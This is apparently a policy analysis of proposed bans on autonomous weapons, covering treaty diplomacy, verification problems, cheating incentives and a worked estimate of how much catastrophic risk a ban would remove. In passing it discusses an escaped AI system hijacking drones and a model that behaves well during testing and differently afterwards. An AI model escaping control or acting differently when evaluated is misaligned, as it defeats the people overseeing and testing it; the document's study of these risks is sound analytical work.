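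This is the sort of line Aguirre wanted states to draw, and the American government drew it in the same week it opposed binding rules in Geneva. But the line is very loose. Under it, a general could personally launch an operation and then let 10,000 drones choose whom to kill, which both versions of the ban would forbid. The weapons talks also seem to have contributed little to the agreement, and Bessent did not mention them in his reported remarks. A closer precedent is the statement by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

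The two governments were still competing hard. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called in September for slower development and stricter safety measures. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The heads of Meta and Nvidia wanted to continue at full speed.

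Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. Outside evaluators and company auditors come from business practice and have no equivalent in the CCW talks, where governments discuss what armies may do.

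The United Nations has linked autonomous weapons more closely to the wider risks of AI. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to create a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But the organisers did not intend the summit to produce a treaty, and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

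Other people want to prohibit superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills to ban it in the United States and Britain. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before another warning. A ban on building superintelligence would resemble a research ban more than a ban on using weapons, because it would have to stop people from creating the system. No autonomous weapons treaty now under discussion would set a precedent for that.

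Some of the same people run both campaigns, which is the clearest connection between them. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (24 September 2026), Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on a New York forum that the institute had co-sponsored with six governments, the ICRC and others. Ministers there called for talks on a binding weapons treaty. The institute's staff can use their experience of one campaign in the other, and they gained that experience without a treaty.

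Researchers who study AI agreements often draw on nuclear treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers nuclear policy a satisfactory template, but argues that humanity cannot yet achieve AI arms control safely and needs more technical research first. If negotiators can already learn from sixty years of nuclear treaties, a treaty on autonomous weapons would teach them less. It would probably help mainly by giving them experience with software, which an army can copy or change far more easily than a missile.

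### How much the precedent could be worth

Suppose states have a 10% chance of agreeing on effective limits to frontier AI in time, and those limits would halve the risk of losing control of AI. If a weapons treaty raised that chance to 11%, it would remove about 0.5% of the risk. If the treaty used up goodwill and lowered the chance to 9%, it would add about as much. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a weak precedent could matter if the later agreement were valuable enough.

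Campaigners also have to consider that a failed attempt at a weapons treaty could make an AI agreement less likely. If success would raise the chance of an AI agreement by 1 percentage point and failure would lower it by 0.25 points, the attempt would make an agreement more likely only if its chance of success were above 20%. This calculation leaves out other effects, such as the lives a weapons treaty might save.

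A binding weapons treaty is unlikely before 2028, while the United States and China are already discussing frontier AI. If those talks go well, an understanding about advanced AI may set a precedent that makes it easier to agree on weapons, the reverse of what Aguirre expected.

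## Whether a ban could be checked, and what it would cost if some states cheated

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others obey it. Without it, a government may secretly keep some weapons in case a rival does the same. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that this fear can lead even honest governments to cheat. Doubts about verification can also keep a country from ratifying a treaty. The US Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999 after senators disagreed sharply about whether anyone could verify it.

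### Why autonomy is hard to see

A piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an inspector usually cannot tell them apart by looking. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a drone that people normally pilot.

An inspector could ask to read the software, but Altmann expects armies to refuse. Even if they agreed, they could install a different version as soon as the inspector left. Altmann concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

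A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. Altmann thinks such a ban would be best for international security, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon.

Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether the weapon acted autonomously. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones could carry the technology.

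### What an inspector could see

Research leaves the least evidence. Five engineers in an ordinary office can write a program that selects targets and test it in simulation without owning a drone. The broad ban forbids this work only if the engineers intend it for a banned weapon, so an inspector would have to discover their purpose, perhaps from emails or a colleague. A military laboratory could claim to be improving the cameras of piloted drones, which both versions of the ban allow. Checking a research ban thoroughly would require access to universities, software companies and even homes, since hobbyists have built paintball turrets that select targets automatically.

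Testing is easier to notice because the drones have to fly. Satellites can watch a test range, and a listening post can pick up radio signals between a drone and its pilot. If drones attack dummy targets without these signals, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. But a lack of radio signals doesn't prove autonomy, because Russian and Ukrainian pilots already control some drones through fibre-optic cables instead of radio. An army could also test the steps separately, letting a drone find targets without attacking one day and practising piloted attacks the next.

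A factory that makes 100,000 drones a year is hard to hide, but inspectors who counted its drones would not know how many were autonomous. Checking the drones' computer chips would help a little. According to Kallenborn, a drone without a specialised AI chip is very unlikely to be autonomous, but a drone with one may still be piloted. The number of pilots an army trains is another clue, but a weak one for cheap drones, because one pilot can use up several in a day.

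Autonomous weapons leave the most evidence when they are used. Drones that react faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that respond together to unexpected events, are probably autonomous. Investigators can also collect wreckage, and a drone that has no way to receive commands must have acted on its own. Kallenborn accepts that armies can make this harder with encryption and self-destruct devices.

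A ban on use is the easiest to check and a ban on research the hardest. But evidence of use comes only after an attack. That may be soon enough to punish a state for a small illegal strike, but too late to prevent a massacre or a coup.

### Why inspections may reveal too much

States could solve many of these problems by letting inspectors go anywhere and read anything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and another state watches it and offers a reward for not building it, such as a better settlement of their disputes. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

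[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state could offer, G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss of the reward. The cheater loses the reward if the other state detects the effort. It also loses the reward if the effort succeeds, because the model assumes a finished weapon becomes known at once.

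Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 39% chance of detecting it. At 15%, the required chance of detection rises to 65%, and at 20% to 94%. A weapon that states can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, and a state that already has piloted drones could make them autonomous very quickly.

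But close monitoring also exposes other secrets. If the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or rearm, the inspected state cannot safely let it in. Suppose monitoring reveals that much once the chance of detection exceeds 60%. The states can then reach a deal in the first case above, but not in the other two.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three very different periods, including the dispute over Iraq's weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow it. The inspections never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which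 would have needed inspections.

Coe and Vaynman observe that a capability needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian technology. They did not examine autonomous weapons, but target-selection software is all three. An inspector who reads the software may learn which camouflage fools a drone that runs it, so the inspection most likely to find a hidden autonomous mode would also be very useful to an enemy.

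The model also implies that a deal is always possible, even over a weapon that would be decisive, if monitoring reveals only whether a state is cheating. A way to prove that a person controlled an attack without revealing anything else would therefore be very valuable.

### Where autonomous weapons fit among other technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They expected agreements to depend on two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is poor, states need more inspections. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets.

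| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed on limits fairly easily | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Weapons can become easier to tell apart from civilian technology over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles that included inspections of space rockets, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, which looked very different from space launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

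Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right category the "dead zone". Of its five technologies, only biological weapons became the subject of a lasting ban, and that ban had serious verification problems.

Autonomous weapons belong in the dead zone with other drones, and they are also hard to inspect in a way that the scheme does not measure. A drone that carries a bomb may look different from one that carries a camera, but inspectors would also have to tell an autonomous armed drone from a lawful piloted one with the same bomb. This would be difficult even if armies stopped using commercial parts.

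Five cases are too few to prove that agreement is impossible, and governments may have refused some agreements simply because they wanted the weapons. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI itself to fail for the same reasons. They think it might be better to regulate behaviour, even though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A rule that a person must approve every attack fits this advice, while a research ban is nearly the opposite of what they suggest.

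### Proposals for checking a ban

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed such a check on behaviour in 2013. Whenever a drone attacked, the army would record what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the commander. A computer would then condense the record into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the record would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash alone.

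The army keeps the record and gives inspectors the hash. Months later, when the record is no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors can ask for it and calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the army has not altered the record. The drone also stores the control station's hash, which shows that it had a link to the station at the time.

This largely avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an enemy would learn almost nothing from a stolen hash. But an army might not record an autonomous attack. Inspectors could catch this by examining the drone's log if the drone survived, but many cheap drones explode on impact. Altmann would keep both sets of data for those drones at the control station, where the army has more opportunity to tamper with the data. He acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating.

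In a shorter piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann added routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store such systems. They expected national intelligence services to find any violation large enough to be a strategic threat. That expectation is reasonable for a secret factory, but less convincing for an army that openly owns a million piloted drones and hides only the software that would make them autonomous.

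CSET's *AI Verification* proposes looking for AI chips in a weapon and checking which functions they control. Inspectors could also detect later changes by keeping a hash of the approved software or attaching a device that monitors the faint radiation from the electronics. These methods might work for a few hundred large aircraft but would be hard to apply to millions of disposable drones.

States could also offer evidence without a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls this demonstrative verification. For example, an army might publish the records of its drone attacks. This could build some trust, but a government that chooses its own evidence can leave out the worst attacks.

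The most cautious assessment is the June 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They compare AI with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but nobody has a comparable instrument for AI.

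Fujimoto and Benz say that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. A model might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards. States have not agreed on how to define the capabilities to forbid, and they have no computer system that they all trust to make sensitive measurements.

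They want AI researchers to take a leading role in solving these problems, working with arms control experts. Their proposals include safeguards that are hard to tamper with, agreements on which code, training data and logs states should share, and limits on the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. Even if they are right, such a limit would miss small attack drones, which need little computing power. It would suit the large models that advise commanders, but neither version of the ban covers those.

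### A ban that failed and a ban that held

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and broke it for about twenty years. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the company had some forty facilities, and about half its staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. An inspector could have visited many of its laboratories and seen genuine medical research.

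*Biohazard*, Alibek's account of his years as a senior manager at Biopreparat, describes how the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part in the Soviet bioweapons program. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 1987 Biopreparat could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week.

The treaty had no inspectors, and other countries had little hard evidence. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the cause was an accident at a military laboratory, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Outsiders began to learn the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and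 ordered its end.

Russia denies that it still has a biological weapons program, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas could not rule out that parts of it survive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also think an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States was cheating too. Without reliable inspections, a government that obeys a treaty has no good way to correct such a belief.

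The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a better record. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, although both superpowers could already build warheads and launch heavy satellites. It had no inspections for orbiting weapons either, as Vaynman and Volpe note, but American officials thought their intelligence services could detect a violation. A 1966 report concluded that it "would be extremely difficult to conceal" orbiting bombs.

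Nobody has found a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty banned placing them there in 1967. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could travel partway round the Earth before dropping its warhead, but the United States did not consider this a violation. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied, so the ban may not last.

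Satellites were much easier to monitor than biological weapons laboratories, and orbiting bombs offered few advantages over missiles on the ground. Work on autonomous weapons is closer to work on biological weapons in how easily a state can hide it, and armies probably want autonomous weapons more than they ever wanted biological weapons or orbiting bombs. We should therefore expect more cheating than the Outer Space Treaty has seen, particularly if the ban covers research.

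### What cheating would cost states that obey

Simpson accepted in 2015 that the world would be better without autonomous weapons, but thought a country should give them up only if its rivals could be held to the same promise. He found enforcement plausible for advanced weapons with visible test programmes and few manufacturers, but very implausible for weapons that people can build in a basement. He also expected defence against a swarm of autonomous weapons to require another swarm, so a country that obeyed a ban might lose its protection as well as its means of attack.

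The United States may also be slow to react when others cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violators and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Bogosian worried that campaigns against autonomous weapons, which mostly influence Western democracies, might weaken those countries without restraining China or Russia. China and Russia would then have less reason to accept a treaty.

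The harm from a violation depends on how long the victim needs to catch up. Suppose a country secretly gives 100,000 piloted drones the ability to choose human targets. Under the narrow ban, its rival may already have studied such software and may own autonomous drones that attack tanks, so it might respond within months. Under the broad ban, a rival that complied would have done none of this work and could need much longer. A research ban is the hardest kind to check, and it also leaves complying states least prepared when another state breaks it.

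The rules on leaving a treaty could lengthen the delay. A party to the CCW must give a year's notice before it withdraws, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow a faster exit after a proven violation, but that would give a dishonest government an easier excuse to leave.

### Where the effort would go instead

Even states that obey a ban may put their money and engineers into other weapons. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the naval powers began to compete in large cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less. Navies still built fewer battleships, but the treaty achieved less than the number of cancelled ships suggests.

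Armies would probably build more piloted drones after a ban on autonomous weapons, but a move into cyber weapons would be more worrying. Engineers who had taught drones to recognise tanks might instead build AI agents that break into computers, a skill that an escaped AI system could use directly. Cyber weapons are also in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, so a second treaty covering them would be just as hard to check.

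A ban might also lead armies to put more effort into AI systems that advise commanders. Even a small shift could cancel some of the ban's benefit, because bad advice in a nuclear crisis could be so deadly. However, armies are already buying such systems for other reasons, and there is no evidence yet of how much effort a ban would shift.

A ban would also remove some of the military work that Bogosian expected to make other AI safer. He thought worried ethics panels and international watchdogs would push armies towards even stricter standards, which engineers could then apply elsewhere.

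This benefit is real but probably small. Armies keep many of their test results secret, so a civilian laboratory may never learn what went wrong. Auditors have also found security weaknesses in American weapons, which suggests that high standards on paper do not guarantee safe products. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and self-driving cars also work in demanding settings, and they share more of what they learn. Some military testing would continue under either ban.

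### What a treaty would leave in place

Supporters of a ban can reply that a treaty also restrains a country's rivals. An army that gives up 100,000 autonomous drones needs less protection if its neighbour gives up the same number. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this reply when monitoring is nearly perfect, because a violation would leave both sides in the same military position as if they had never made a deal, and they would have saved the cost of the weapons until then. Monitoring of autonomous weapons is far from perfect, so the reply is only partly convincing.

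A treaty without the largest powers would restrain fewer rivals, but it might still influence countries that don't join. The treaty on cluster bombs has done this by damaging the reputation of countries that use them, according to Uppsala University (2026). The same source found that the most durable verification arrangements arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Governments may not feel this way about autonomous weapons until after a disaster.

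States that obeyed the ban would also keep their other deterrents. Both versions of the ban allow piloted drones, missiles, fighter jets and missile defences, and neither affects nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had a large secret advantage in biological weapons for years but never used it against the United States, which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A secret fleet of autonomous drones would probably not change the balance between nuclear powers unless it could find and destroy most of the other side's nuclear forces.

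Small countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have more to lose. If a larger neighbour attacked with illegal autonomous drones, proof of the violation might bring sanctions months later, by which time the neighbour could have occupied the capital.

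## A worked estimate of how much risk a ban would remove

The four questions about likelihood, dependence, compliance and substitution fit into a short formula. For each route to catastrophe,

risk removed = p × d × c × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe by that route without a ban, and d is the share of that chance that depends on autonomous weapons. Compliance, c, is the share of the banned weapons that states give up, and r is the share of the benefit that substitutes such as piloted drones cancel out. Suppose p is 10%, and d, c and r are all 0.5. The ban then removes 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 percentage points, so the chance falls from 10% to 8.75%. To get the overall effect, we add up the reductions for all the routes, add the value of the treaty as a precedent and subtract any danger the ban creates.

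Nobody can measure most of these inputs, so all the values of d, c, r and p below are illustrative, though surveys give some idea of the size of each p. Rough numbers are still better than vague words. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds.

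The formula also assumes that giving up half the weapons removes half the danger that depends on them. This may overstate the benefit of a ban, since an escaped AI system might need only one country's drones, and the rulers most tempted to use the weapons in a coup may be the least likely to give them up.

### How likely each catastrophe is

The best match for p for loss of control comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts and other forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly before 2030, and at 1% if it progresses slowly. These figures cover AI catastrophes of every kind, so 5% is somewhat high for loss of control alone, but they leave out any loss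 of control that kills 10% of the population or less.

The probability depends heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but an event of that size could fall far short of a catastrophe.

Other surveys give similar figures for very bad outcomes. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the researchers in another survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought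 many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction.

Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. If AI were a main cause of a fifth of the experts' 5% risk, p for an AI-caused war would be 1%.

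There is no comparable figure for a seizure of power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. A country can become authoritarian without a small group using AI to take lasting control, so the example below uses a much lower figure of 1%.

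### One worked case

The example assumes that the broad ban is already in force, and covers the period to 2050.

| Route | p | d | c | r | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| War | 1% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.070 |
| Seizure of power | 1% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Precedent | | | | | 0.025 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.316** |

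For loss of control, d is low because a vastly superior AI system would barely need existing weapons. A value of 0.1 would fit if about one takeover in nine came from a moderately capable system that depended heavily on such weapons. A ban would lose half its benefit because the system could hijack piloted drones instead.

War has a d of only 0.2 because AI could also cause a war through bad advice or errors in nuclear command. Autonomous weapons therefore add p times d, or 0.2 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. For comparison, the median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from about 5% to about 10%. Someone who held all these views would put the risk without an invasion at about 3.3%. Autonomous weapons would then add 0.2 points if they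 raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 28%.

That effect is modest, but the estimate could still be too high. The median respondent did not think even an accidental nuclear detonation would change the risk of a catastrophe, which suggests that experts expect governments to recover from some very serious accidents.

A seizure of power depends more on autonomous weapons, because they remove a ruler's need for willing soldiers, and piloted drones are a poor substitute. But a ruler planning a coup has little reason to obey a treaty, so c is lower.

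The precedent adds 0.025 percentage points to the reduction in risk if the treaty raises the chance of an effective agreement on frontier AI by one percentage point and that agreement would halve the 5% risk of losing control.

The table leaves out mass killing with cheap drones because such an attack would probably fall short of a global catastrophe. Smaller attacks may still be likely. *What happens when war gets automated?*, published in 2026 by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, cites a 75% chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that autonomous drones would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. If the chance of a mass killing on the scale of civilisation were 0.1%, and d were 0.9, c 0.4 and r 0.5, a ban would remove another 0.018 percentage points of risk.

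Altogether, the ban in the table removes about a third of a percentage point of the 7% total risk from the three routes, or roughly 4.5% of it.

### How large the costs would have to be

Each of the four inputs lies between 0 and 1, so the result can be negative only if the ban also adds risks. Suppose some engineers who leave weapons projects build AI agents for hacking instead, and this raises the risk of losing control from 5% to 5.05%. Suppose also that states that obey the ban become slightly easier to attack, which raises the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Together these changes add 0.1 points of risk, which leaves a net reduction of about 0.22 points.

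The ban would do more harm than good if the risk it added exceeded 0.316 percentage points. Raising either of these 5% risks by more than about 6% of its current value, for example from 5% to 5.4%, would be enough. Nobody has good evidence on whether the ban would add that much risk.

### How the answer changes for different readers

| Case | Risk removed before costs | After costs of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
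| Worked case | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Only vastly superior AI is dangerous | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| War is the main danger | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| War is the main danger, but the great powers mostly ignore the ban | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Broad ban with low compliance | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Narrow ban | 0.17 | 0.07 |

A reader who thinks only vastly superior AI could escape human control might lower d for that route from 0.1 to 0.01. The ban would then do almost nothing about loss of control, but it would still remove about two thirds as much total risk as before, because war and seizures of power don't require such a system.

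Someone who fears war most might set p for war at 3% and d at 0.4, which raises that route's contribution from 0.07 to 0.42 points. But that person also has the most reason to worry about whether the United States and Russia would comply. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the United States promised in its 2025 national security strategy to dominate autonomous weapons. If c for war falls to 0.1, most of the extra benefit disappears.

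The worked case assumes optimistic compliance with a treaty that forbids research. If c is 0.2 for loss of control and war and 0.1 for seizure of power, the three routes contribute only 0.11 points. If states broke the treaty this often, it would probably not set a useful precedent, so the table includes no benefit from precedent.

In the row for the narrow ban, compliance is the same as in the worked case, but r rises to 0.8 for loss of control and 0.9 for war because autonomous drones that attack vehicles stay legal. It rises only to 0.3 for seizure of power, since a ruler facing crowds mainly needs weapons that target people. On these numbers, the broad ban removes more risk through the three routes than the narrow ban does, as long as compliance with it is at least half as good as compliance with the narrow ban.

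The research clause contributes little in this example. Suppose a treaty kept the rest of the broad ban but left research lawful, and armies could replace slightly more of what they gave up, raising r by 0.05 on every route. The three routes would then contribute 0.27 points instead of 0.29. If leaving research out also improved compliance by about a tenth, say from 0.5 to 0.55, the weaker treaty would remove slightly more risk. That improvement in compliance seems plausible, because a treaty that allows research is easier to check and would meet less resistance.

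### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for loss of control and leaves everything else in the worked case alone.

| Input for loss of control | Range | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% to 25% | 0.20 to 0.92 |
| d | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| c | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| r | 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.22 to 0.39 |

The total depends most on the chance of losing control, partly because a higher chance also makes the precedent more valuable. Compliance matters more if it changes on every route at once, but even raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 on every route has a smaller effect, moving the total from 0.10 to 0.59.

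However, disagreement about p explains less of the dispute than it appears from the table. In the worked case, the ban directly removes 2.5% of the risk of losing control, whether that risk is 1% or 25%. Someone with a high p should care more about every policy that affects the risk, including better ones than a weapons ban, and worry more that a ban would push engineers into building hacking agents. To decide whether a ban is a good way to reduce the risk, we need to know how much the risk depends on autonomous weapons.

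### Bogosian's weighing of harms and benefits

In 2019 Bogosian concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one. He thought neutrality was also reasonable, but found no good case for spending effort to oppose them.

Bogosian was asking a broader question than the formula covers, because he also counted the effects on ordinary wars. Civilians had made up a large minority of the direct deaths in many recent conventional wars. If half the dead are civilians and automation saves every soldier, total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. If three quarters are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. He thought either increase was unlikely.

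He made a similar calculation for warships' Phalanx guns, which had killed two people in accidents. Replacing nine of these guns with eighteen manual ones on four American ships that suffered fatal incidents would have put 36 more sailors on board. At the death rate on those ships, two or three of the extra sailors would have died.

Losing these real benefits would count against a ban. But Bogosian calculated his figures as if the alternative to an autonomous weapon were a soldier in danger, when it could often be a piloted drone. He later thought automation might save 650,000 lives. A ban with a c of 0.5 and an r of 0.3, the values used for war in the worked case, would give up about 230,000 of those. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, that loss equals 0.023 percentage points of risk, so it does not reverse the result.

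Bogosian also accepted some of the dangers. He thought an arms race would probably increase the risk from AI with the wrong aims. He saw a small chance of serious autocracy, and he thought the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle was more important than accidents or moral dilemmas. He supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. When a reader objected that the weapons would mostly strengthen bad governments, he agreed that democracies were less likely to use them for policing.

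His views roughly correspond to a d of 0.01 for loss of control, no net effect from war, the same contribution from seizure of power as in the worked case, and no effect from precedent. The ban would then remove about 0.11 points before costs and almost nothing after costs of 0.1, which is close to his neutral position. He and a supporter of a ban can therefore agree about coups but reach different conclusions because they disagree about escalation and escaped AI.

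### Why Founders Pledge preferred other measures

*Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022) took the danger more seriously but also advised against prioritizing a ban. Founders Pledge's summary of the investigation, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, describes the weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with general AI more likely. It argues that campaigners focus on humanitarian harm and neglect these strategic risks.

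Ruhl advised donors to support research and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines and agreed rules of behaviour that make an accidental war less likely. He also wanted them to focus on the countries most likely to use the weapons before trying to include every country.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed from this advice. Officials, officers and AI experts imagined a crisis in 2030, with Chinese and American drones crowding the South China Sea, and tested how different agreements might affect it. They considered marking drones to show how autonomous they are, keeping drones out of certain areas, and promising that drones would not fire first. The proposals covered both piloted and autonomous drones, so they avoid much of the substitution that weakens a ban and are easier to check than a ban.

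Williams and colleagues provide numbers for one such measure, a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. If that risk is 5%, the reduction is 1.25 percentage points, about four times the total in the worked case. The experts gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted, but thought $500 million of funding could raise that to 25%. That increase would remove 0.125 points of risk on average. A campaign for the broad ban would have to raise the chance of a treaty by about 40 percentage points to remove the same amount of risk.

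This comparison depends heavily on whose forecasts one trusts. The superforecasters started from a 1% risk, expected the network to reduce it by 15%, and thought the $500 million would raise the chance of adoption by only 8 percentage points. On their figures, the spending would remove 0.012 percentage points of risk, and a ban campaign could match that by raising the chance of a treaty by about 4 percentage points.

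A hotline between presidents would also do nothing to stop one of them from seizing power at home. In the worked case, reducing this risk accounts for nearly a third of the ban's benefit, so a donor who worries most about coups has less reason to follow Ruhl's advice.

### Common errors

People can easily count one catastrophe twice. Suppose the 1 percentage point of risk from war includes 0.3 points from cases where the fighting leads to a coup. Counting those cases again under the risk of a seizure of power would overstate the ban's benefit by about 0.03 points, which is more than the value of the precedent.

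A larger error is to assume that every state obeys a treaty it has signed. Setting c to 1 on every route raises the total in the worked case from 0.32 to 0.74. A campaign for the broad ban might also fail to produce a treaty. If it had a 10% chance of success, its expected benefit would be only about 0.03 points before costs.

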